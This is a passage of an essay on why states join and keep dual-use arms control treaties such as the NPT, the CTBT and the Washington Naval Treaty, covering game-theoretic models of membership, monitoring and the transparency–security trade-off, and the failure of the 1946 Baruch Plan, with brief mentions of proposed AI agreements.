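# Why states join and keep dual-use arms control treaties, and what that implies for AI agreements

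## Why joining and complying are separate problems

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, some pesticide ingredients are also ingredients of nerve gas, and a facility that grows microbes for vaccines could grow them for weapons. Since the Second World War, states have negotiated treaties that restrict the military uses of such technologies but allow most civilian uses. The best known are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Most states belong to all three.

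Membership of dual-use arms control treaties needs explaining, because a state that stayed out, or joined and cheated, could keep a weapon its neighbours had given up. Researchers disagree about why governments join anyway, and about whether the treaties change what governments do or mostly record what they already wanted. Both questions have arisen again with artificial intelligence (AI), a dual-use technology for which politicians and researchers have proposed international limits.

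### From signature to exit

International law does not force states to join treaties, but a state that consents to one must observe its commitments in good faith. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, places this principle at the foundation of the international legal system. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* applies the word "treaty" to any binding written agreement between states under international law, so a "convention" or "protocol" can be just as binding as a document called a "treaty".

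A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signature expresses a state's willingness to continue with the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. A signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty itself does not bind it until it ratifies. The interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can accede instead, if the treaty or all its parties allow it. Accession is a single act with the same legal effect as ratification. It usually comes after the treaty has entered into force, so a late joiner can see which states are already in before committing.

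Arms treaties commonly allow members to withdraw. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, has no end date, but a party may withdraw on six months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests" (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). Because a government can reconsider its decision to join, a treaty has to remain worth belonging to.

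Scholars have studied whether states comply with treaties more than whether they join them. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states mostly keep their treaties because a norm of international law requires it, and that formal sanctions are rare and seldom work. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance looks good because states avoid demanding agreements. On that view, a clean record may reflect only a selection effect, meaning that the states that join are those that would have behaved well anyway.

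In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), the economist Scott Barrett faults the Chayeses for considering compliance without asking who joins, and their critics for treating staying out of a treaty and cheating on it as the same act. A norm can hold states to the promises they make, but no norm obliges them to make any.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaty

Barrett studies public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did not help provide them. An intact ozone layer is the usual example, and a world with fewer nuclear-armed states is somewhat similar. Public goods tempt states to free-ride, enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without restraining themselves. No world government exists to prevent this, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members prefer to stay in and outsiders have no reason to join.

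Suppose that a state loses 5 by restraining itself, and that its restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 2. The payoffs depend only on how many states restrain themselves.

| States restraining themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 |

Suppose each state that restrains itself gives up 5 units of benefit and provides 2 to every state, including itself. One state acting alone loses 3. Two states acting together each lose 1, since each receives 4 and gives up 5. With three, each receives 6 and gives up 5, which makes a treaty just worth having. A fourth state now receives 6 without restraining itself. If it joined, it would receive 8 but keep only 3 after giving up 5, so it stays out.

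The three members stay in, even though outsiders do much better, because the treaty needs all of them. If one left, the remaining two would again face a benefit of 4 against a cost of 5 and would abandon restraint too, so the leaver would drop from 1 to 0. In a treaty of four, a member that left would go from 3 to 6, because the other three would still be willing to carry on without it.

Barrett's general rule is that a stable treaty's membership is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. Here 5 divided by 2 is 2.5, so the treaty has three members, no matter how many states exist. With ten states, universal restraint would be worth 150 in total. The stable treaty yields 45, and 42 of that goes to the seven states outside it.

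Discouragingly, the rule implies that near-universal treaties are sustainable where there is little to gain from them. In one of Barrett's own examples, a state that restrains itself gives up 149 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A treaty can then hold all 150 states in the world, but each ends up only 1 better off. If each state instead gave up 5 and provided a benefit of 2, universal restraint would leave each of the 150 states 295 better off, but only three would join. Barrett had already concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such agreements improve little on having none when many countries share the resource.

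Members could threaten to give up restraint unless every state takes part. Barrett tests this threat with a second model, in which states interact repeatedly and can punish a defector. Suppose one state has defected and now returns to restraint to make amends, while the others suspend theirs for one period as punishment. Each punisher receives 2 in that period. If they had forgiven the offender at once, each state would have received 1 in a group of three, or 3 in a group of four. A group of three will therefore carry out the punishment, but a group of four would rather forgive, and a would-be defector can work that out in advance. The limit is three again, this time because members of a larger group lose more by punishing a defector.

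Barrett concludes that a threat strong enough to keep a state in a treaty is also strong enough to make it comply, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty. That seems right for the problems he had in mind, but he assumes that every state can observe what every other state does. Rivals can react when a government openly refuses to sign an arms treaty, but if it signs and then builds weapons in secret, it benefits from their restraint until they find out. Compliance with arms treaties therefore remains a separate problem from joining them.

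### What the result depends on

This example assumes that the states are identical and that no state is paid to join or penalised for staying out. Each assumption is false for some real treaty, and relaxing them has different effects.

Real states differ most in how much they lose by holding back. A state that lost 1 instead of 5 would hold back whatever the others did, because its own benefit of 2 would exceed the loss. Barrett believes that something like this happened with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer: every industrial country had reason to ban them even if no other country did, and the hard part was bringing in poorer ones. A state with no weapons programme and no enemy nearby may look similar, but it still loses something, because it gives up an option that it might want in thirty years.

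Side payments are benefits, such as money or technology, given to a state in return for joining or complying. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) argues that they have almost no effect on their own when the agreement still has to be self-enforcing, because someone must then make the payers pay. Under the Montreal Protocol, Barrett writes, the money turned the problem of cutting rich countries' emissions into one of getting rich countries to fund poor ones.

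Penalties change the example more. An outsider that joins loses 5 and gains 2 from its own restraint, a net loss of 3 however many members the treaty has. A penalty of more than 3 on outsiders would therefore make joining the better choice for all of them, as would a members-only benefit worth more than 3. The Montreal Protocol penalizes non-parties by restricting trade with them. Such threats can be hard to believe because cutting off trade hurts both sides. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty, which gave them their own reason to restrict trade.

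He also models everyone as benefiting equally from everyone else's restraint. That simplification is tolerable for the spread of weapons to many countries, but it fits two rival great powers badly, because most of the benefit of one side's restraint goes to the other side.

### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause prevents a treaty from binding anyone until a set number or list of states has ratified it. Multilateral nuclear arms control treaties usually set a number and may also name particular states, according to a seminar announcement from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

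The clause makes each state's decision decisive. If ten states have the same payoffs as before and the treaty needs all ten to take effect, a state that refuses can no longer free-ride on the other nine. It gets nothing because the treaty never starts, whereas it gets 15 by ratifying. On paper, the clause raises membership from three to ten.

If one state refuses to join, the other nine may not let the treaty die, because they would then receive 0 each, whereas rewriting the clause and going ahead would give them 13 each. A state that expects them to go ahead will refuse and receive 18. In Barrett's model, only a threshold of three avoids this problem. Barrett also observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, which suggests that the clause often only marks the point at which it is safe for states to start.

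*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) examines why countries that know they are tempted to free-ride would agree to bind themselves. In its model, the countries choose the minimum participation threshold, and a binding clause can sustain a coalition of some but not all of them. This result is more hopeful than Barrett's.

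Negotiators can also set the threshold for entry into force too high. The CTBT enters into force 180 days after every state listed in an annex has ratified it. This requirement was meant to prevent free-riding, but it gives each listed state a veto. More than 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, nine listed states had still not ratified it and one state had withdrawn its ratification, according to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A few governments have therefore kept the treaty from entering into force for all the others, even though its organisation, the CTBTO (2026), reports near-universal membership and describes entry into force as a central priority of its work in 2025.

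### Reciprocity and the time it takes to catch a cheat

The usual explanation for compliance between two rivals is reciprocity, meaning that each keeps to the limits as long as the other does and drops them if the other cheats. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by arming while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both arm, and worst if it alone holds back. The only rational outcome of a single round is for both sides to arm, but when the game is repeated, it can be rational for both to hold back.

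Let T be what a state gets per period from cheating while the other complies, R what it gets from mutual restraint, and P what it gets from mutual arming, with T larger than R and R larger than P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. Each side restrains itself until it catches the other cheating and then arms for good. If cheating goes unnoticed for L periods, the cheat collects T for L periods and P ever after, while a state that complies collects R throughout. With later periods discounted, the two streams are worth:

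Complying: R/(1 − δ)

Cheating: [T(1 − δ^L) + P·δ^L]/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, then δ^6 is about 0.53 and δ^7 is about 0.48, so a state does better by complying only if the other side would detect cheating within six periods.

The other numbers matter as much as the lag. A more patient government, with δ at 0.95, would still comply with a detection lag of up to thirteen periods, while a less patient one, at 0.8, would tolerate only three. If a secret lead were worth 9 instead of 5, the longest permissible lag would fall from six periods to two. A treaty on a weapon that promises a decisive advantage therefore needs much faster detection than one on a weapon that gives a slight edge. A more harmful arms race has the opposite effect, and lowering P from 1 to −3 raises the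 limit from six periods to thirteen.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition with different notation and treats the lag as a measure of how hard an agreement is to monitor. Inspections can shorten the lag, but inspections good enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. Quick detection also doesn't help if states cannot tell what they have detected. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, makes reciprocity depend on the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection, which dual-use technology makes difficult. For example, a satellite may photograph a new enrichment plant on the day it opens without showing whether the uranium will go to reactors or bombs.

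The terms of the deal also affect compliance. R can differ between the two sides, and the side that gets less has more reason to cheat. Fearon shows that an even agreement is the easiest to enforce between equally powerful states. A weaker state will tolerate an unequal one because it has more to lose if cooperation collapses.

Fearon's main point, however, is about what happens before there is anything to enforce. States first have to choose among several possible treaties, and caring about the future, which helps compliance, makes that choice harder. A better deal that will last for decades is worth a long wait. He models the negotiation as a contest in which each side holds out for its preferred version and the first to give in ends it. Call the two versions x and y on a scale from 0 to 1, let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses per year without a deal, and let r be the rate at which both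 discount the future. When the dispute isn't settled at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If the two versions of a deal lie 0.2 apart and each state's costs are 0.1, the expected delay is two years at a discount rate of 10% a year and ten years at 2%. The patient governments that make the best treaty partners may therefore take the longest to join. Fearon's model allows only two possible deals and assumes that new offers are too costly to make, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

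### When each side would rather restrain itself

The formula for reciprocity leaves out the loss an honest state suffers while the other side cheats. That loss doesn't affect whether a state is tempted to cheat, but it strongly affects whether a state dares to join a treaty.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show how fear can prevent cooperation. If all the hunters keep their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. Any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which he likes less, but then the rest go hungry. The players rank the outcomes as they would in the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual restraint now comes first and exploiting the other side second. Nobody wants to cheat a partner who is certain to cooperate, but each may still defect out of fear that the other will.

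How confident a state must be that the other side will restrain itself depends on how bad it would be to be caught unarmed. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other side also restrains itself is at least one half. If being caught unarmed is worth −5 instead of 1, the required chance rises to seven in eight, even though the payoffs from arming are unchanged. Jervis regards the fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the security dilemma, the problem that many of the measures a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. States that can survive being cheated, because they are large, hard to invade or quick to rearm, can wait and see. He cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two camps disagreed about how bad it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a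 crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

Governments can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. It compares Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommends going ahead without mentioning the option of neither side building.

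If arms control is a stag hunt, a treaty mainly serves to reassure states, and they should join when they believe that others will comply. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, finds this pattern in the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Signs that the regime was working, such as wide membership, strong verification and effective enforcement, explain changes in who joined over time better than American pressure does. Joining and complying are then separate problems that affect each other, because states decide whether to join based on whether they expect others to comply. Reassurance is limited, however, because no government can bind its successors. A partner that prefers restraint today may have leaders who want something else in ten years.

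These games don't include a way to tell which one two governments are playing. Fearon complains that most of the work in such theories goes into deciding what states' preferences are, which the theories don't specify. A general can see a treaty as a prisoner's dilemma while a foreign minister sees the same treaty as a stag hunt. Researchers can settle which game applies only by checking the historical record for each case.

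### Five families of explanation

In *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (2025), Stephen Herzog starts by observing that most states have legally given up nuclear weapons, even though doing so is risky for every state because nobody can predict the security environment decades ahead. He sorts the research on that record into five camps.

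In explanations based on national security, which are closest to the models above, a state joins because it is safer when its rivals are limited than when everyone is free to arm. In explanations based on international pressure, it joins because of what stronger states threaten or offer, which are the penalties and side payments that Barrett's example leaves out. In explanations based on global norms, governments come to regard a weapon as something a respectable state does not own. The influence of norms is hard to express as a payoff, and it is hard to test because a government that acts from interest will often claim to act on principle.

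Treaty-contingent benefits are advantages that a state can get only by joining, such as access to civilian technology. They address free-riding directly because, unlike public goods, they are unavailable to states that stay out. Domestic politics, the last of the five, matters because presidents, parliaments, armed forces and industries within a state want different things, so the legislature may not ratify a treaty that the government has signed.

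The explanations overlap, and a state may join for several of these reasons at once. Herzog judges that existing research is not yet enough to decide between them and calls for more attention to how the causes combine.

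## The Baruch Plan: why atomic energy was not put under international control in 1946

In 1946 the members of the United Nations tried to agree on international control of atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb, but the Soviet Union was already working on one. The talks never produced a treaty, so no state had to choose between complying and cheating. The United States would have had to give up its bombs, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance of building any. The two governments could not agree on which should happen first.

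Secrecy offered the United States little protection in the long run. In November 1945 the US president and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons and called for international control. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946 with a mandate to eliminate atomic weapons and promote peaceful uses of atomic energy.

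### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to Baruch's speech

The American government needed a plan to take to the Commission, so Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare one. The committee passed the drafting to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others how atomic energy worked. In less than two months the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

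The consultants decided that a ban backed by inspectors would not be enough. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to mine and refine the world's uranium and to run every plant that could make material for bombs. States could still do research and operate power stations under licence, with fuel from the Authority. This arrangement would have made violations much easier to recognise. Inspectors would not have had to work out what a plant that could make bomb material was really for, because it would have been a violation for anyone but the Authority to run one.

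The boundary between safe and dangerous activities was less reliable than the consultants hoped. They counted on "denaturing", mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it harder to use in a bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a speculative fix that later experience did not support. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, criticised denaturing soon after the report came out.

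In March President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he put much more emphasis on punishing violations.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), the Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Its staff would have free access to every country, and one of their first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. States would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants.

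Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic violations because he thought there would be no time for debate. He estimated that a state might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how once an adequate control system was operating effectively. Baruch gave no date and left the timetable to the Authority's charter, which the members still had to negotiate.

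### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. A committee under the Security Council would oversee compliance, and the veto would remain. Baruch had already dismissed this approach in his speech, arguing that nobody would have faith in a promise without guarantees behind it.

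According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. But he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

The Soviet position then shifted, at least on paper. The historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet case was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals. Stalin approved two days later. By the end of the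 year, both governments officially favoured inspection, but they still disagreed about the veto and about when the United States would give up its bombs.

In late December, the Commission voted on its report, which included Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was enough to defeat the plan, because the report went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. OSTI describes the talks that continued into 1948 as token.

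### Why neither side would go first

Baruch's order of steps required the Soviet Union to make concessions it could never reverse. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium resources. The early survey would have revealed the resources and probably much of the scientific progress. The United States would still have had its bombs, factories and bombers, and could have decided afterwards whether to go on, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

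The survey also carried a military risk for the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s American planners struggled to choose targets there because they knew so little about the country, and several American generals favoured a preventive war. An inspector's map of mines and reactors would have served as a target list, which makes this an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off.

The problem predated Baruch's plan. In the letter that accompanied the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Acheson's committee stressed that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. Like Baruch's plan, the report proposed releasing American knowledge in stages, and it put the construction of the bomb last. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year programme. This caution seemed reasonable in Washington,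 but *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs for most of the transition.

Gromyko's proposed sequence would have left the United States exposed. It would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, long before anyone could have built a system to detect a secret Soviet programme. American officials also regarded the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army, which remained much the larger force in Europe as the United States sent its soldiers home. If the Soviet Union had broken its promise, the Americans could have started building bombs again, but they would have lost their lead and might already have faced an invasion of Western Europe.

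An example with invented numbers illustrates how much trust each side needed to move first. Suppose each government values working international control at 4, and values moving first and then having the other stop halfway at −5. If the Soviet Union values an arms race at 2, it should move first only if it thinks the United States is at least 78% likely to follow through. The United States already has the bomb, so an arms race is worth more to it, say 3, and it would need the Soviet Union to be at least 89% likely to follow through. The country that is ahead therefore needs more trust than the one behind before it will move first, even when both fear betrayal equally.

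Moving in stages is meant to reduce what a state loses if its partner stops. If the Soviet loss in the example were −1 instead of −5, a 60% chance would be enough. But some steps were hard to divide. A government cannot hide its uranium again after revealing where it is, and the United States would lose its monopoly when it gave up its last few bombs.

Apart from the timing, someone had to decide when each stage was complete. According to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission would decide this itself. The Soviet Union had just lost a vote there by ten to none, with only Poland joining it in abstaining, and Skobeltsyn expected any international controlling body to be American in practice. The consultants had tried to ease such fears by spreading the Authority's plants across many countries, so that no state would be left far behind if the system collapsed. But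 Baruch feared that a government might seize those plants, and spreading them would have shortened the United States' warning time.

The veto mattered less than Baruch made it seem. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, even go to war, without the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had almost no strategic value. Soviet leaders still had a reason to keep it, because without it a majority friendly to Washington could have authorized an attack on them in the United Nations' name. Baruch had promoted his demand to end the veto so strongly to the American public that he could not easily drop it.

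### Was the offer meant to be refused?

Some historians blame the American terms. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one view that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. They also report a milder, more common view that Baruch and his team thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one. By mid-1946 Truman had lost interest in making concessions, and his administration was negotiating largely so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for failure.

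The evidence better fits the milder version, in which Baruch was content with a Soviet refusal but did not seek one. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants seem to have believed in their plan, and it already contained most of the features that the Soviet Union disliked, though Baruch made the terms harsher. Groves was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. A government that believed him had little reason to concede much for an agreement, and Fearon's bargaining model predicts long delays when waiting does little harm to either side. Any plan that preserved the American lead until the end would also have looked unfair to the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relates this difficulty to proposals for AI.

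On the other reading, no American offer would have worked. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and he thought he could rely on a larger army until he caught up. Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, writes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counterproposal helped them do that. Even the November concession on inspection fits this account, because it answered Skobeltsyn's complaint about how the Soviet position looked.

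Gromyko came to the same conclusion forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This recollection leaves Stalin's motive unclear. Better terms would have changed nothing if he wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, but if he wanted one because he expected them to keep theirs, the two countries were closer to Jervis's stag hunt. The cables record what Stalin told his diplomats to say, so they can't show how he would have responded to better terms, which nobody offered him.

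Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan would have failed even without some of the causes of its failure. They doubt that better-informed policymaking or clearer proposals would have rescued it. Success would have required a much larger change, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status or far less conflict over Europe and Asia. They also suggest that a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in nuclear and conventional strength. That seems right, since two equal powers can give up the same things at the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later avoided the problem by not requiring the existing nuclear powers to disarm first.

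The American lead in atomic weapons was smaller and ended sooner than officials believed. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Groves kept the figures so secret that Truman was shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Opening the stockpile to inspection would have shown Moscow the same thing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about sixteen years earlier than Groves's estimate implied. If American officials had expected a Soviet bomb so soon, they would have had less reason in 1946 to think they could do without a deal, though they would still have had to persuade Stalin to accept one.

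## Arms limits between rival great powers, from the Washington Naval Treaty to New START

Rival great powers have sometimes limited their weapons by treaty, although the atomic talks of 1946 failed. Five naval powers capped their battleships in 1922, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union began half a century of limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Two or three rivals can do this more easily than a hundred states, because free-riding is harder and each can respond to cheating by building up its own weapons.

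Restraint also saves money, because two equal rivals that both arm often end up much poorer without being any safer. Yet arms control treaties are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, largely without agreed limits on arming, and argues that the main obstacle is the transparency–security trade-off.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

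After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford or did not want to pay for. In February 1922, at a conference in Washington, they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Power | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
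| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The five powers also agreed to scrap many existing and half-built ships and to start almost no new capital ships for ten years. Any later ones had to stay under 35,000 tons, with guns no larger than 16 inches.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States gained equality with the Royal Navy without having to persuade Congress to pay for a larger fleet. Britain, deep in debt, avoided a naval race against a richer country. Italy won naval equality with France. The French resented this, but they could not have afforded a race either, and they remained free to build submarines.

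Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. Its navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget, and the United States could easily have outbuilt it. Japan's choice therefore fits Fearon's point that a weaker state will tolerate an unequal deal. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines, so a Japanese fleet 60% the size of the American one could expect an advantage close to home. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%.

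The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, but measuring them was much harder. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships or the size of their guns. The Admiralty thought a small excess in tonnage might escape notice but a large one would not. It was right about the small excesses, since Japan and Italy both built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit. But it was too confident about guns. When Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens in the late 1930s, after the treaty had ended, American intelligence believed for years that its 18-inch guns were 16-inch ones.

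Competition partly moved to cruisers, because the treaty capped the size of each one but not their total tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total for Britain, the United States and Japan. By then many Japanese officers regarded Japan's lower ratio as dangerous and humiliating. Japan demanded equality in 1934, the other powers refused, and in December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The Washington treaty ended on 31 December 1936. Japan left openly through the exit clause, so better monitoring would not have kept it in.

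### When rivals can do without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman use a model of two states to work out which weapons rivals can limit. The states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. One state could arm in secret to get a larger share. The other, called the monitor here, watches for this and can respond with an attack, sanctions or an arms race. In a deal, the monitor offers the first state better terms, and the first state refrains from arming.

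If the monitor relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance per period that the monitor detects arming that has not yet succeeded | ? |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.2 |
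| S | What the two states together gain from having a deal | 4 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the weapon | 14 |
| V | What it can expect if the deal collapses before then | 4 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Arming for one period lowers the payoff by 0.2 and gives a 10% chance of gaining 10 in the next period. That chance is worth 0.95 now, so the temptation is 0.75.

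The left-hand side is a cheat's expected loss. The monitor can reward compliance with at most the 4 units that the deal saves, because with any larger reward it would be better off without a deal. The cheat loses this reward if it gets the weapon, since the model assumes that everyone then knows, or if it fails and the monitor detects the attempt. If the monitor never detects failed attempts, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.38. Detection adds 3.42τ. The total must reach 0.75, so τ must be at least 0.37/3.42, or about 0.11.

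An 11% chance of detection is enough here because the cheater has only a 10% chance of success in the same period. If the cheater were more skilled and λ were 0.2, τ would have to be about 0.31. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It plays the same role as the detection lag in the reciprocity condition, but it is based on the chance of detection instead of the time detection takes.

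Dual-use technology lowers τ, which makes the requirement harder to meet. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons, and Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later compared technologies in this respect.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because an honest state might still be punished. False alarms are likely to be common with dual-use technology.

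### How inspections can make a deal unsafe

Suppose the monitor's own intelligence gives it only a 5% chance of detecting that the other state is arming, which is too low for a deal. The other state could raise the chance to 20% by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, even for a weapon that could be built quickly and would shift the balance of power dramatically.

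But inspectors may also learn where air defences are weak or where a leader sleeps. If this information makes an attack attractive enough, the monitor may prefer attacking to keeping the deal. The inspected state therefore needs some assurance that the monitor will not use what it learns, and Coe and Vaynman call this the security requirement:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

M is the monitor's expected payoff from a war or arms race that starts while inspections are in place. The right-hand side is the total value the two states can divide, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. In the example, conflict without inspections would give the monitor 12 and the other state 4, and destroy the remaining 4.

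A deal still works if inspections raise the monitor's war payoff from 12 to 13 and lower the other state's from 4 to 3. The monitor then needs at least 13 to stay peaceful, which leaves up to 7 for the inspected state. That state would get only about 4.8 by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. The chance of detection needed for the deal to hold rises slightly to 14%, still below the 20% that inspections provide.

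If inspections raise the monitor's value, M, to 16, no deal is possible, because the inspected state is left with only 4 and could get 4.8 by expelling the inspectors and arming. This can happen even if neither state plans to cheat. The highest M that still allows a deal is about 15.2.

How much inspections reveal about a country's other defences depends on what else is near the weapon. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and civilian firms sometimes run them, so inspecting them reveals relatively little. Turning nuclear material into a bomb is a smaller operation that could take place on many military bases, so inspectors would have to see much of a country's defences to rule it out. Inspections are also riskier for a closed society, which has more left to reveal, than for one whose newspapers already report on its armed forces.

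### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose the cases themselves, so the evidence shows more clearly that the trade-off mattered in these rivalries than how often it prevents treaties elsewhere.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to check that it was giving up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Outside intelligence was inadequate. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

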